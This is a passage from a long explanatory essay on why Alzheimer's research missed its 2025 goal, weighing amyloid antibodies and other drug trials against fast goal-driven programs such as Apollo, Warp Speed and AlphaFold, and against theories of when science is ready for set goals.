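In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described two abnormalities in the brain of a woman who had died with severe memory loss. He saw clumps, now called *plaques*, between the nerve cells and twisted fibres, now called *tangles*, inside them. In the 1980s biochemists found that plaques are mostly amyloid-beta, a short fragment that enzymes cut from a larger protein, and that tangles are mostly tau, a protein that normally helps support a nerve cell's internal scaffolding.

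The *amyloid hypothesis*, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, puts these findings in a causal order:

1. The brain makes too much amyloid or clears too little of it, and the excess sticks together.
2. The build-up inflames the tissue, disturbs signalling inside nerve cells and leads tau to form tangles.
3. Nerve cells lose their connections and die.
4. Memory fails, followed by speech, judgement and the ability to live independently.

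According to KIRO 7's *An experimental Alzheimer's drug shows promise targeting a different brain protein*, Alzheimer's plaques start to form about two decades before symptoms appear, so a person whose memory fails at 75 may have had the disease since 55.

The best evidence that excess amyloid can start Alzheimer's came from genetics. Some families carry mutations in the gene for amyloid's parent protein, or in the enzymes that cut it, and the members who inherit them develop dementia in middle age. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the chromosome that carries the parent gene. More than 90 percent of them develop dementia if they live long enough, most of them in their 50s or earlier, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025). In 2012 researchers in Iceland found a rare variant of the gene that reduces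 amyloid production and protects its carriers. These findings make a strong case, but they come from people whose amyloid was high or low all their lives, so they don't show that removing it at 75 would help.

The amyloid hypothesis was still very attractive to drug companies because it traced the disease to a single protein. Chemists could try to block the enzymes that make the protein or use antibodies to clear it. Biologists also bred mice that made human amyloid, and many amyloid drugs improved their memory. But most of these mice developed plaques without the tangles and heavy cell loss of the human disease, so the experiments mainly tested the first step in the hypothesis.

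### Hundreds of compounds and one approval

Between 1993 and 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved five drugs for Alzheimer's disease. All of them ease symptoms for a while without slowing the underlying damage. The FDA approved no new Alzheimer's drugs in the next decade.

Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, found 413 trials of 244 compounds in the US government's public register for 2002 to 2012. Only 28 percent of the compounds in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, advanced to phase 2, and only 8 percent of those in phase 2 advanced to phase 3, the large trials that regulators require. Only memantine, which treats symptoms, won approval. None of the drugs meant to slow the disease had beaten a placebo on its trial's main measure.

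Cummings and colleagues calculated a failure rate of 99.6 percent for Alzheimer's drugs, leaving out the 14 compounds still in phase 3. This is slightly too high, because they counted compounds still in phases 1 and 2 as failures. But excluding those as well (about 70 in early 2014) would leave roughly one success in 160. They gave a success rate of 19 percent for cancer drugs, although other studies have found rates below 10 percent.

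Companies also ran far fewer trials for Alzheimer's than for cancer. In early 2014 the register listed 108 ongoing trials of Alzheimer's treatments and 1,438 of cancer treatments.

### The 2025 goal

The National Alzheimer's Project Act became US law in January 2011, and in May 2012 HHS published a national plan whose first goal was to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025.

NIH funding for research on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, according to *National Alzheimer's Project* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. That is almost nine times as much, before adjusting for inflation.

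When the deadline passed, HHS acknowledged that the disease was "not yet entirely preventable or treatable". The word "entirely" overstated the progress, because no drug prevents Alzheimer's. Doctors had two drugs that modestly slow it in people at an early stage, and two newly cleared blood tests that help to detect it. HHS also counted more than 80 regions of the genome that researchers have linked to the disease.

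GAO found that HHS had never set near-term targets with numbers and dates for the project as a whole. The department therefore had a deadline but no agreed way to tell, in 2017 or 2021, whether it was on track.

The nine-fold increase in public funding probably did little for the two drugs. Most of it came after 2015, but doctors began testing one of them, lecanemab, in patients around 2010. Eisai and Biogen, which make the drug, paid for its main trial (*Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*). Public money helped more with the blood tests, at least one of which relied on samples and data from NIH-funded research.

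### Two antibodies

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that attach to amyloid so that the brain's immune cells will remove it. Patients receive lecanemab by infusion every two weeks and donanemab monthly. A large trial of each drug enrolled people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia whose brains contained amyloid, and randomly assigned about half of them to a placebo.

Both trials used the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes, a scale from 0 to 18 on which higher scores are worse. *Amyloid-beta antibody treatment in Alzheimer's disease* lists its six domains: memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care.

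| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Points saved compared with placebo | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Slowing of decline | 27 percent | 29 percent |
| Brain swelling on scans | 12.6 percent | 24 percent |
| Small brain bleeds or traces of them | 17 percent | 31.4 percent |

In the lecanemab trial, people on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on average and people on placebo by 1.66. The drug group therefore worsened by 0.45 points, or 27 percent, less. *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.67 for the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

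That interval also helps to explain the earlier failures. It implies that a trial needs about 850 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as lecanemab's. Between 2002 and 2012, phase 2 trials of antibodies and vaccines averaged 102 participants. A company running a trial that small could easily have missed a drug as good as lecanemab, or seen promise in a useless one and paid for a phase 3 trial. On average, phase 3 trials had more than 1,300 participants and lasted more than two and a half years.

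Most of the swelling and bleeding showed up only on scans. In the lecanemab trial, 2.8 percent of people on the drug had swelling that caused symptoms, while 1.7 percent of people on placebo had any swelling at all. These side effects are occasionally fatal. *Advancements in Pharmacological Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease* reports three treatment-related deaths in the donanemab trial. According to *Updated safety results from phase 3 lecanemab study in early Alzheimer's disease*, lecanemab caused no deaths in the main trial, but nine people died in its extension, and investigators judged four of those deaths possibly related to the drug.

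### Do patients notice the difference?

Supporters describe the 0.45 points as about five months of decline at the placebo group's pace (27 percent of 18 months), while critics describe them as 2.5 percent of an 18-point scale. One of the critics is Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's Disease*, a collection of comments for journalists, he says the benefits are too small for an individual patient to notice.

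*Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* reaches a similar conclusion using the donanemab trial's own standards. The trial's main measure was a different scale, which runs from 0 to 144. Its investigators had defined the smallest change that matters as 5 points for people with mild cognitive impairment and 9 for those with mild dementia. On average, people given donanemab declined 2.92 points less than those given a placebo.

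But those thresholds describe a change in one person, and 2.92 is an average over hundreds. Every patient might have gained about 3 points, or one in four might have gained 12 while the rest gained nothing. The trial can't show which happened, because nobody knows how any particular patient would have done on the placebo.

Whether the gap grows is more important. If lecanemab slows the disease itself by a quarter, a lead of five months after 18 months should become ten months after three years. If it only relieves symptoms, the lead should stay about the same or disappear. Researchers can check this because patients on placebo could start taking the drug when each trial ended. If the drug protected the brain, people who started it 18 months earlier should stay ahead of those who switched from placebo. Howard says the emerging data show no difference between the two groups after three years.

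Others read the long-term data more favourably. Hoffman, in *Cochrane finds Alzheimer's drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review*, reports data suggesting that the benefits continue for up to four years. But once everyone in a study takes the drug, researchers can only compare them with similar patients outside it, who may differ in ways that affect how fast they decline. Comparing early and late starters is more reliable, although people drop out of that comparison too.

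The dispute intensified in April 2026, when Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of seven amyloid antibodies in 20,342 people. Its review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, calls the effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months "trivial". Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on an antibody, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers advised researchers to turn to other mechanisms.

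Only two of the 17 trials tested the drugs that doctors now prescribe. Bart De Strooper, of the UK Dementia Research Institute, objected that averaging successes with failures must produce a weak result. He is right that a patient considering donanemab learns little from the failure of a different antibody ten years ago. But leaving out the failures would not answer Howard's objection that the effect is too small even in the two successful trials.

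### When the markers improve and the patients don't

Brain scans can show within months whether a drug is removing amyloid, but measuring its effect on memory takes more than a year. Amyloid removal was therefore an obvious intermediate measure, and the FDA came to rely on it. In 2021 the agency approved the antibody aducanumab because it cleared amyloid plaques, although only one of its two large trials had shown a benefit to patients. Its maker, Biogen, dropped it in 2024. In January 2023 the FDA gave lecanemab provisional approval on the same basis, followed by full approval that July after it had examined the main trial.

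Amyloid clearance was a poor guide to how much patients would benefit. *Initial Experience with Lecanemab and Lessons Learned in 71 Patients* reports that 68 percent of the people treated in the lecanemab trial had cleared their amyloid on scans by 18 months, but decline slowed by only 27 percent. Donanemab cleared it in about 80 percent. If amyloid drives tau, removing it should have slowed the spread of tangles, but *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer's disease* notes that tau scans showed no significant difference between donanemab and placebo. Tau markers in blood and spinal fluid did improve with lecanemab, so the evidence that removing amyloid affects tau is mixed.

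Cochrane concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to be associated with a meaningful benefit. Hardy, one of the two scientists who proposed the amyloid hypothesis, replied that successful treatments remove amyloid and unsuccessful ones do not. (He has consulted for Eisai and for Eli Lilly, which makes donanemab.) Both statements could be true, because an antibody may have to clear most of the amyloid to help at all, and still help only a little.

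The scans were more useful for choosing doses. Chris Rowe, an Australian neurologist whom Hoffman interviewed, says that 0.1 percent or less of an injected antibody reaches the brain, and that companies at first gave far too little. Scans can quickly show that a dose is too low, but not whether clearing plaques faster will help patients more. Psychiatric Times' *Latest Alzheimer Disease Data* (2025) reports that the newer antibody trontinemab reduced plaques by 92 percent in an early trial, but the study's main results aren't due until mid-2030.

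Markers have misled researchers working on other targets too. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, looked promising because people who took it for those conditions seemed less likely to develop dementia. The maker, Novo Nordisk, tested it in two trials with 3,808 participants. Alzheimer Europe's *Novo Nordisk announces topline results from the Evoke and Evoke+ trials* (2025) reported that the drug had improved markers of the disease without delaying its progress. In the full results, *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (2026), patients on the drug worsened by 2.3 points over two years in one trial and 2.2 in the other, compared with 2.3 and 2.1 on placebo.

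Results came out in 2026 from a phase 2 trial of Biogen's diranersen, which reduces the amount of tau that cells make. The trial tested several doses in about 400 people. Higher doses lowered tau more, but the lowest dose seemed to help patients most, according to the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *Diranersen Results at AAIC Provide First Evidence That Targeting Tau May Slow* (2026). That dose slowed decline by 26 percent after 18 months.

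In November Biogen raised the figure to 38 percent after two years. BioSpace's *CTAD 2026* (2026) notes that the result comes from 60 treated patients and 115 in the comparison group, and isn't statistically significant. The trial also failed in its main aim of showing that larger doses work better. One explanation is that lowering tau helps only when the reduction is small. Another is that the low-dose group did well by luck, which is common when investigators compare several small groups and report the best. Biogen plans a larger trial.

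### Did one hypothesis crowd out the others?

Many critics blame the failure on the field's devotion to amyloid. The journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical news outlet STAT in 2019 that researchers with other ideas had struggled for decades to get grants and publish papers because colleagues who believed in the amyloid hypothesis judged their work. The neurobiologist Karl Herrup made a similar case in his 2021 book *How Not to Study a Disease*.

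The trial records support a milder version of this criticism. Of 146 compounds meant to slow the disease that Cummings and colleagues classified, 70 targeted amyloid, 13 targeted tau and 62 aimed to protect nerve cells in other ways. (They also wrote that 145 of the 221 trials of such drugs targeted amyloid, but they gave the same number, 145, for all trials of small-molecule drugs, whatever the target, so this figure may be a mistake.) Companies therefore aimed nearly half of their compounds at amyloid and neglected tau, but they also tested dozens of alternatives, which failed too.

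Those 70 compounds were also much less varied than their number suggests. They worked in different ways, but almost all depended on the assumption that lowering amyloid would help people who already had symptoms. In the problem-choice model, these routes shared a necessary part, so adding more of them did little to protect the field if that part turned out to be unsolvable.

If good rival ideas were held back by a lack of money, they should do well now that they have it. According to the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *New Diranersen Data at CTAD Mark Continued Progress Toward Combination Therapies* (2026), nearly three-quarters of the 158 drugs now in trials target something other than amyloid and tau. The largest recent test of such a drug, semaglutide, failed.

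A second drug, a pill called AR1001 that is related to Viagra, had ambiguous results in November 2026. In a year-long trial with 1,535 people, BioSpace reports, it slowed decline by 31 percent, or 0.44 points, among the 604 who took no other Alzheimer's medicine. Across all participants the difference was only 0.11 points, which chance could explain. Among the other 931, then, those on AR1001 must have done about 0.1 points worse than those on the placebo. The drug may interact with the older medicines, or the good result may be partly luck. The investigators had named the smaller group in advance as one of their two main tests, so its result deserves more weight than if they had picked the group afterwards.

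None of the alternatives has yet clearly beaten the antibodies, which counts against the strongest form of the charge. That doesn't prove the field blameless, because trials can only test ideas that somebody has already developed in a laboratory. If reviewers rejected early work in the 1990s, nobody can know how many drugs it might have led to. Tau drugs may also have come late because chemists needed many years to turn the type of molecule used in diranersen into safe medicines for the nervous system.

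The crowding-out explanation became more popular after a scandal. In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and their colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that a particular cluster of amyloid molecules impaired memory in rats. In 2022 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* that the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag had found signs that someone had altered the paper's images, and *Nature* published a retraction in 2024. Other scientists had cited the paper more than 2,000 times, and it probably drew some grants and researchers towards small clusters of amyloid.

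Very little of the amyloid hypothesis depended on the 2006 paper. Hardy and Higgins had published the hypothesis 14 years earlier, the genetic evidence came from other laboratories, and companies were already testing amyloid drugs in patients. Neither approved antibody was designed to target the amyloid cluster that the paper described. Lecanemab came out of research on a mutation that causes early dementia in a Swedish family.

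### Did treatment come too late?

Supporters of the hypothesis say the target was right but the trials failed because the patients were too ill. Paul Morgan, a biochemist at Cardiff University, compared clearing plaques from people with symptoms to "shutting the stable door after the horse has bolted". Steve Macfarlane, an Australian psychiatrist, told Hoffman that many early trials enrolled people whose disease was too advanced.

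Treatment may have come too late in the disease, since amyloid has been accumulating for some twenty years by the time memory fails. The donanemab trial seems to support this explanation. The drug slowed decline by 35.1 percent among people with low or medium tau, whose disease was less advanced, but by 22.3 percent when the analysis also included people with high tau, according to *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*.

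Most of that contrast arises because people with less tau decline more slowly anyway, so a similar reduction in points is a larger percentage of their decline. On the 144-point scale, the drug reduced decline by 3.25 points in the first group and 2.92 in the whole trial. On the 18-point scale, it reduced decline by 0.67 and 0.70 points. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that earlier treatment preserves more ability.

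A direct test would be to clear amyloid from people who have plaques but no symptoms. In a trial reported in 2023, healthy older people with amyloid received the antibody solanezumab for about four and a half years, and it did not slow their decline. But solanezumab attaches to loose amyloid and doesn't remove plaques, so we can infer little from this result about stronger drugs. Companies had already begun similar trials of lecanemab in 2020 and donanemab in 2021. Such trials are slow because healthy people decline gradually, and a company that learns in year five that it chose the wrong dose has to start again.

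### Seeing the disease in a living brain

For most of the twentieth century, doctors could confirm Alzheimer's disease only by examining the brain after death. Researchers first scanned amyloid in living patients in the early 2000s, and the FDA approved a scan for general use in 2012. HHS expects better tests to transform research, because they let investigators find patients earlier and see how they respond. The newest tests need only a blood sample, and GAO reports that they can help diagnose the disease or rule it out with more than 90 percent accuracy. Diagnosis used to require an expensive scan or a spinal tap.

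Without scans, companies gave amyloid drugs to some people who had no amyloid. Eli Lilly tested solanezumab in two large trials that ended in 2012, and later analysis suggested that about a quarter of the participants with mild dementia did not have amyloid plaques. If a drug works only in people with amyloid and a quarter of participants have none, the average effect shrinks to three-quarters of its size in people with amyloid. The number of participants needed to detect it then rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.75², or about 1.8, for example from 850 to about 1,500.

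Lilly's third trial of solanezumab enrolled more than 2,000 people, all of whom had tested positive for amyloid, and it still failed in 2016. The lack of amyloid scans made the early trials less informative and probably delayed the field by several years, but it can't explain why the drug also failed in patients known to have amyloid.

### A disease with several causes

Officials at HHS and patient groups told GAO that Alzheimer's and related dementias are complex diseases with varied causes, and that progress towards a cure is difficult and unpredictable. They have an interest in this explanation because it excuses a missed deadline, but autopsies give it some support. Most people with dementia have more than one kind of damage in their brains, often plaques and tangles together with blocked small blood vessels or deposits of other proteins.

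This would explain why removing amyloid helps only a little. If three processes are each killing nerve cells, a drug that completely stops one of them still leaves the other two. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* stresses that drugs aimed at other targets have also failed to change the course of the disease. We would expect those failures if no single target were enough, but also if researchers had not yet found the right one.

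Trials of drug combinations could help separate these possibilities. Macfarlane expects doctors to be giving amyloid and tau drugs together within ten years, and the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation considers diranersen a good partner for the antibodies because it lowers tau without affecting amyloid. To find out whether two drugs work better together than apart, investigators have to compare four groups of patients: those taking both drugs, only the first, only the second, and neither.

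## Why did some goal-defined programs succeed quickly?

The American government missed its 2025 goal for Alzheimer's disease, but it has reached other goals that looked just as ambitious when it set them. It built an atomic bomb during the Second World War, landed people on the Moon in 1969, and backed vaccines against COVID-19 that reached patients within a year of the virus's discovery. None of these programs could switch to an easier target, yet none took decades, so a fixed goal is not enough on its own to make research slow.

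| Program | Goal | From approval to first success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Build an atomic bomb | January 1942 to July 1945 | $22 billion (2008 dollars) |
| Apollo | Land people on the Moon and bring them back | May 1961 to July 1969 | $98 billion (2008 dollars) |
| Operation Warp Speed | Deliver a safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine | May to December 2020 | $12–18 billion by the end of 2020, depending on the count |

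In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for Congress, Stine (2009) estimated that the bomb and the Moon landing each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in the program's most expensive year.

### A bomb, a landing and a vaccine

The Manhattan Project started from a recent discovery. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found evidence that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Physicists soon showed that each split, or fission, releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A bomb needs this chain reaction to grow extremely fast.

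The scientists who built the first nuclear reactor could measure how close they were to a self-sustaining chain reaction. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. After ten rounds, 1,000 neutrons become about 350 if *k* is 0.9, and about 2,600 if *k* is 1.1. In 1941 Enrico Fermi built a test pile of uranium oxide and graphite at Columbia University and calculated from it that even an infinitely large pile would have a *k* of only 0.87. Purer materials raised *k* above 1 by the following summer, and on 2 December 1942 his team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Like amyloid removal for Alzheimer's, *k* was an intermediate measure. But a chain reaction sustains itself when *k* is at least 1, so Fermi did not risk spending years raising it and then learning that it didn't matter.

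The Manhattan Project needed more than a working reactor to build a bomb. In 1942 nobody knew the best way to make the explosive material, so the project paid for several methods at once. One site used three methods to separate the rare form of uranium that splits easily, and another made plutonium in reactors. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, found that the reactor-made plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons for the simplest bomb, which fires one piece of metal into another. They kept that design for uranium and switched to crushing a ball of plutonium with explosives, and both bombs worked.

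The Manhattan Project was quick but far over budget. Its planners had estimated about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and it spent $2.2 billion by 1946, about 15 times as much. According to Stine, the leaders of Congress in effect gave the War Department unlimited funding in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about the project. Fusion researchers never had funding on those terms.

President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing within the decade in May 1961, when the United States had put one man in space for 15 minutes. The physics was old, though. Spiegelman had complained that the planners of a war on cancer lacked their equivalent of Newton's laws, and rocket engineers had the laws themselves. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had used them in 1903 to publish an equation for a rocket's gain in speed:

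gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass before the burn ÷ mass after it)

A spacecraft must gain about 3.1 kilometres per second to leave Earth orbit for the Moon, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.1 kilometres per second. The spacecraft's mass before the burn must therefore be e^(3.1/4.1), or about 2.1, times its mass afterwards. More than half of the mass the rocket lifts into orbit must be propellant for this burn.

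With calculations like this, NASA's engineers could compare whole routes on paper. In 1962 they decided to leave the main ship circling the Moon and send down a small lander, because this took much less mass than landing everything. In the problem-choice model, having several routes to choose from saves work only if researchers can tell beforehand which is easiest, and NASA largely could.

NASA then tested the parts in turn. Astronauts practised docking in Earth orbit, Apollo 8 circled the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the landing. A fire during a launch rehearsal in January 1967 killed three astronauts and delayed crewed flights for more than a year and a half. But after each flight, engineers knew within days what had worked.

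Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020, four months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus. Vaccine researchers already knew from work on SARS, which broke out in 2002, and the related disease MERS that antibodies against the spike protein on these viruses' surface can block infection. By 2017 researchers had found how to lock the MERS spike into the shape that the immune system most needs to recognise. Others had spent decades learning to deliver messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, into human cells.

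The government backed six vaccines of three types and paid manufacturers to make doses before the trials had finished. All six relied on the spike protein, just as the 70 compounds in Alzheimer's research relied on amyloid, but this time the shared assumption was right.

The COVID-19 vaccine trials produced clear results quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. By November, 162 people in the placebo group had caught COVID-19 and 8 in the vaccine group had. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. The trial took less than four months, partly because the virus was spreading fast. By contrast, the trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab took 18 months to find a difference of 0.45 points, and doctors still argue about whether patients can notice it.

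Pfizer took no Warp Speed money to develop its vaccine, but it had an order worth almost $2 billion if the vaccine succeeded. Officials aimed to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then. Axios' *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) points out that even the best vaccines achieve little if millions of people refuse them, or if politics keeps them from the countries that need them most. Warp Speed's goal was to produce a vaccine, which its planners could do without persuading everybody to take it. A program with the goal of ending the pandemic would have looked much less successful.

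### A contest with a clear score

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for showing that the sequence of amino acids can be enough to determine the shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence then became a famous goal, because finding the shape by experiment could take months or years.

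In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and give teams only the amino acid sequences. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. For example, a prediction that gets 40, 70, 90 and 100 percent scores 75. Since nobody outside the laboratories knows the shapes, teams can't succeed by tuning a method until it fits known cases.

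For most of the contest's history, the best teams scored about 40 or less on the hardest proteins, those with no known related structure to copy. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached nearly 60 with AlphaFold. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 across all proteins. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

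A clear score wasn't enough on its own, because teams had one for 24 years before the first big jump. In that time, the data and methods available to them improved. Experimenters had been depositing protein structures in a public archive since 1971, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of them. At a common estimate of roughly $100,000 each, those structures would cost $17 billion to replace. Biologists had also sequenced millions of related proteins, which helps because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together as proteins evolve. The neural-network methods came from computer scientists who mostly worked on images and language. DeepMind solved the remaining problem in about four years because other people had spent decades making it small enough to solve that quickly.

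### Why the Moon and not the slums?

Americans often asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not fix its slums. The economist Richard Nelson examined the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). He thought politics was part of the reason, since poor neighbourhoods have less influence than aerospace companies and people disagree about what should be done for them. But even a government that wanted to turn a failing school into a good one, and had the money, would not have known a reliable way to do it. NASA's engineers had hard problems too, but they knew how to find out whether a solution worked, and they could finish the job without changing how millions of people behaved.

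Another difference in Stine's comparison is who uses the result. The government wanted the bomb and the Moon rocket for itself and did not need either to be cheap. Energy research has to produce something that people will buy at the market price and that does little damage to the environment. In 2008 dollars, the Department of Energy and its predecessors spent $118 billion on energy technology between 1974 and 2008, more than Apollo cost. Between 1975 and 1980 they spent about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average. But the threat of a German bomb had given the Manhattan Project a single goal, while worries about oil supplies and prices gave energy research several goals that sometimes conflicted.

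### Three rules for technological fixes

Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, turned this line of thought into a test in a 2008 article in *Nature*. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists their rules for telling which problems research can solve quickly:

1. The technology "must largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution".
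2. The effects of the fix must be "assessable using relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
3. Research has the best chance of making a decisive difference to a social problem when it "focuses on improving a standardized technical core that already exists".

Sarewitz and Nelson's main example contrasts vaccination with teaching children to read, which both matter to everybody and have both been studied for more than a century. A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to make a child immune, so a nurse in a badly run clinic gets almost the same result as one in a good hospital. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes them on how well vaccination works in America despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". The success of a reading method depends much more on the teacher, the class and what happens at home.

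Vaccination also has clearer results than reading instruction. A vaccinated child either catches measles or doesn't, and because the benefit is so visible, doctors, parents, schools and insurers can work together without first agreeing on a theory. Reading has tests, but educators disagree about what they should measure and how to respond to the scores. Vaccine makers have been improving the same basic technology since the 1790s, while no method of teaching reading has dominated for long. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote that there is no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective, even over a century.

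That last claim is probably too strong. In 2000 a federal panel pooled 38 studies and found that children learn to read better when teachers systematically teach the links between letters and sounds. But schools were slow to adopt the method, and its success depends on trained teachers, the difficulty Sarewitz and Nelson describe. Knowledge that isn't built into a device has to spread through training, incentives and organisations.

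They also say that when a problem fails the test, governments should fund the research to gain basic knowledge, with success likely only in the long term and a significant chance of failure, and should not promise results soon. The campaigners for the War on Cancer and the planners of the 2025 Alzheimer's goal did promise results soon. Alzheimer's drugs do badly on all three rules, because clearing amyloid changes the disease only a little, doctors dispute whether the benefit matters, and there was no working treatment to improve. Fusion does better, because nobody would argue about whether a plant was delivering electricity, and many laboratories have improved a standard design, the tokamak. But the tokamak is a standard design only for confining plasma, and there is no equivalent for the blanket or the inner walls.

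Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that following the rules can't guarantee progress, because invention is always uncertain, and that progress can happen without them. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery in 1800 with no body of theory to guide him and no existing device to improve. Almudi and colleagues propose using the rules to screen out unpromising technologies, and suggest how to combine experts' opinions. Experts rate a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula turns the three ratings into a single score. The formula must treat the rules equally, must never give a lower score when a rating rises, and must give 0 if any rating is 0.

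Multiplying the ratings is one simple formula that meets these conditions. A technology with ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.16, although its average rating is 0.67. The low score makes sense if one serious weakness can block progress. But the battery would have scored 0 or close to it before Volta built one, so a funder who used the formula to reject projects would have rejected his.

The rules also produced a poor forecast. Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and concluded that research should concentrate on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Since then, the cost of electricity from new solar farms has fallen by about 90 percent, while air-capture machines remove far less than a ten-thousandth of the world's emissions. The comparison is unfair because governments subsidised solar power much more heavily,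 but a reader who followed the rules in 2008 would still have chosen the wrong technology.

America's synthetic fuels program met all three rules and failed. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas substitutes from coal and shale, with a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Such fuel directly replaces imported oil, output is easy to measure in barrels, and Germany had already run its air force on fuel made from coal. The corporation's engineers could make the fuel, but not at a price buyers would pay. Then oil prices fell, and the corporation closed in 1986. Stine also lists environmental problems, poor administration and a lack of support from the Reagan administration among the reasons.

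### When is a science ready for a goal?

Three West German scholars, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, had approached the question in the 1970s through the history of science. They called their thesis *finalization*, from the Latin word for an end or purpose. Mayntz and Schimank (1998), in *Linking Theory and Practice*, explain that it divides the life of a field into three phases, borrowing from Kuhn:

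- Before the field has a paradigm, researchers explore and compete over basic theories.
- Once it has a paradigm, the theory itself determines which problems to solve next.
- When the theory is mature, several ways of developing it are equally possible and interesting, so scientists need demands from outside to choose among them.

On this view, an outside goal harms a field that is still building its theory, and guides it well only once that theory is in place. The proponents meant that a goal could then direct new science as well as the application of finished knowledge. In fluid mechanics, for example, physicists had the equations for the flow of air and water by the 1840s, but they couldn't use them to calculate the drag on a wing. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl worked out how the thin layer of fluid next to a surface behaves, and for decades afterwards the needs of aircraft designers shaped how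 he and others extended the theory.

The group tested the thesis on fields with fixed goals. *The Political Direction of Scientific Development* (van den Daele, Krohn and Weingart, 1977) drew on studies of seven fields, including cancer research, plasma physics and education. Fusion isn't named as one of the seven, but it was the main purpose of West Germany's largest plasma laboratory. The group's later collection covers cancer but not plasma physics. *Summary of Contributions* (Böhme, van den Daele and colleagues, 1983) lists its case studies as agricultural chemistry, cancer research, and a comparison of fermentation research with fluid mechanics.

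Cancer research counted as still exploratory, which would make a 1971 campaign for a cure premature. The search for a human leukaemia virus fits this judgement well, since its planners failed at their goal while their grantees helped to find the genes behind cancer. Childhood leukaemia fits it poorly, because doctors learned to cure half of their patients before anyone knew which genes caused the disease. Plasma physics is hard to place, because physicists had the basic equations in the 1950s but couldn't predict how fast heat would leak out of a tokamak.

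Critics also saw that difficulty as a weak point, because they doubted that any theory is ever complete in the way the thesis requires. Others objected on political grounds, fearing that governments would use the thesis to take control of research. The publisher of *Finalization in Science* (2011), a reissue of the group's essays, describes the German debate of 1976 to 1982 as lively and often bitter. Mayntz and Schimank think that the politics almost prevented a calm discussion. They report that later studies of energy, environmental and cancer research confirmed the basic insight that outside goals influence research and needn't harm it, but also modified the scheme so much that its phases were no longer clearly distinct.

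### Cases that fit badly

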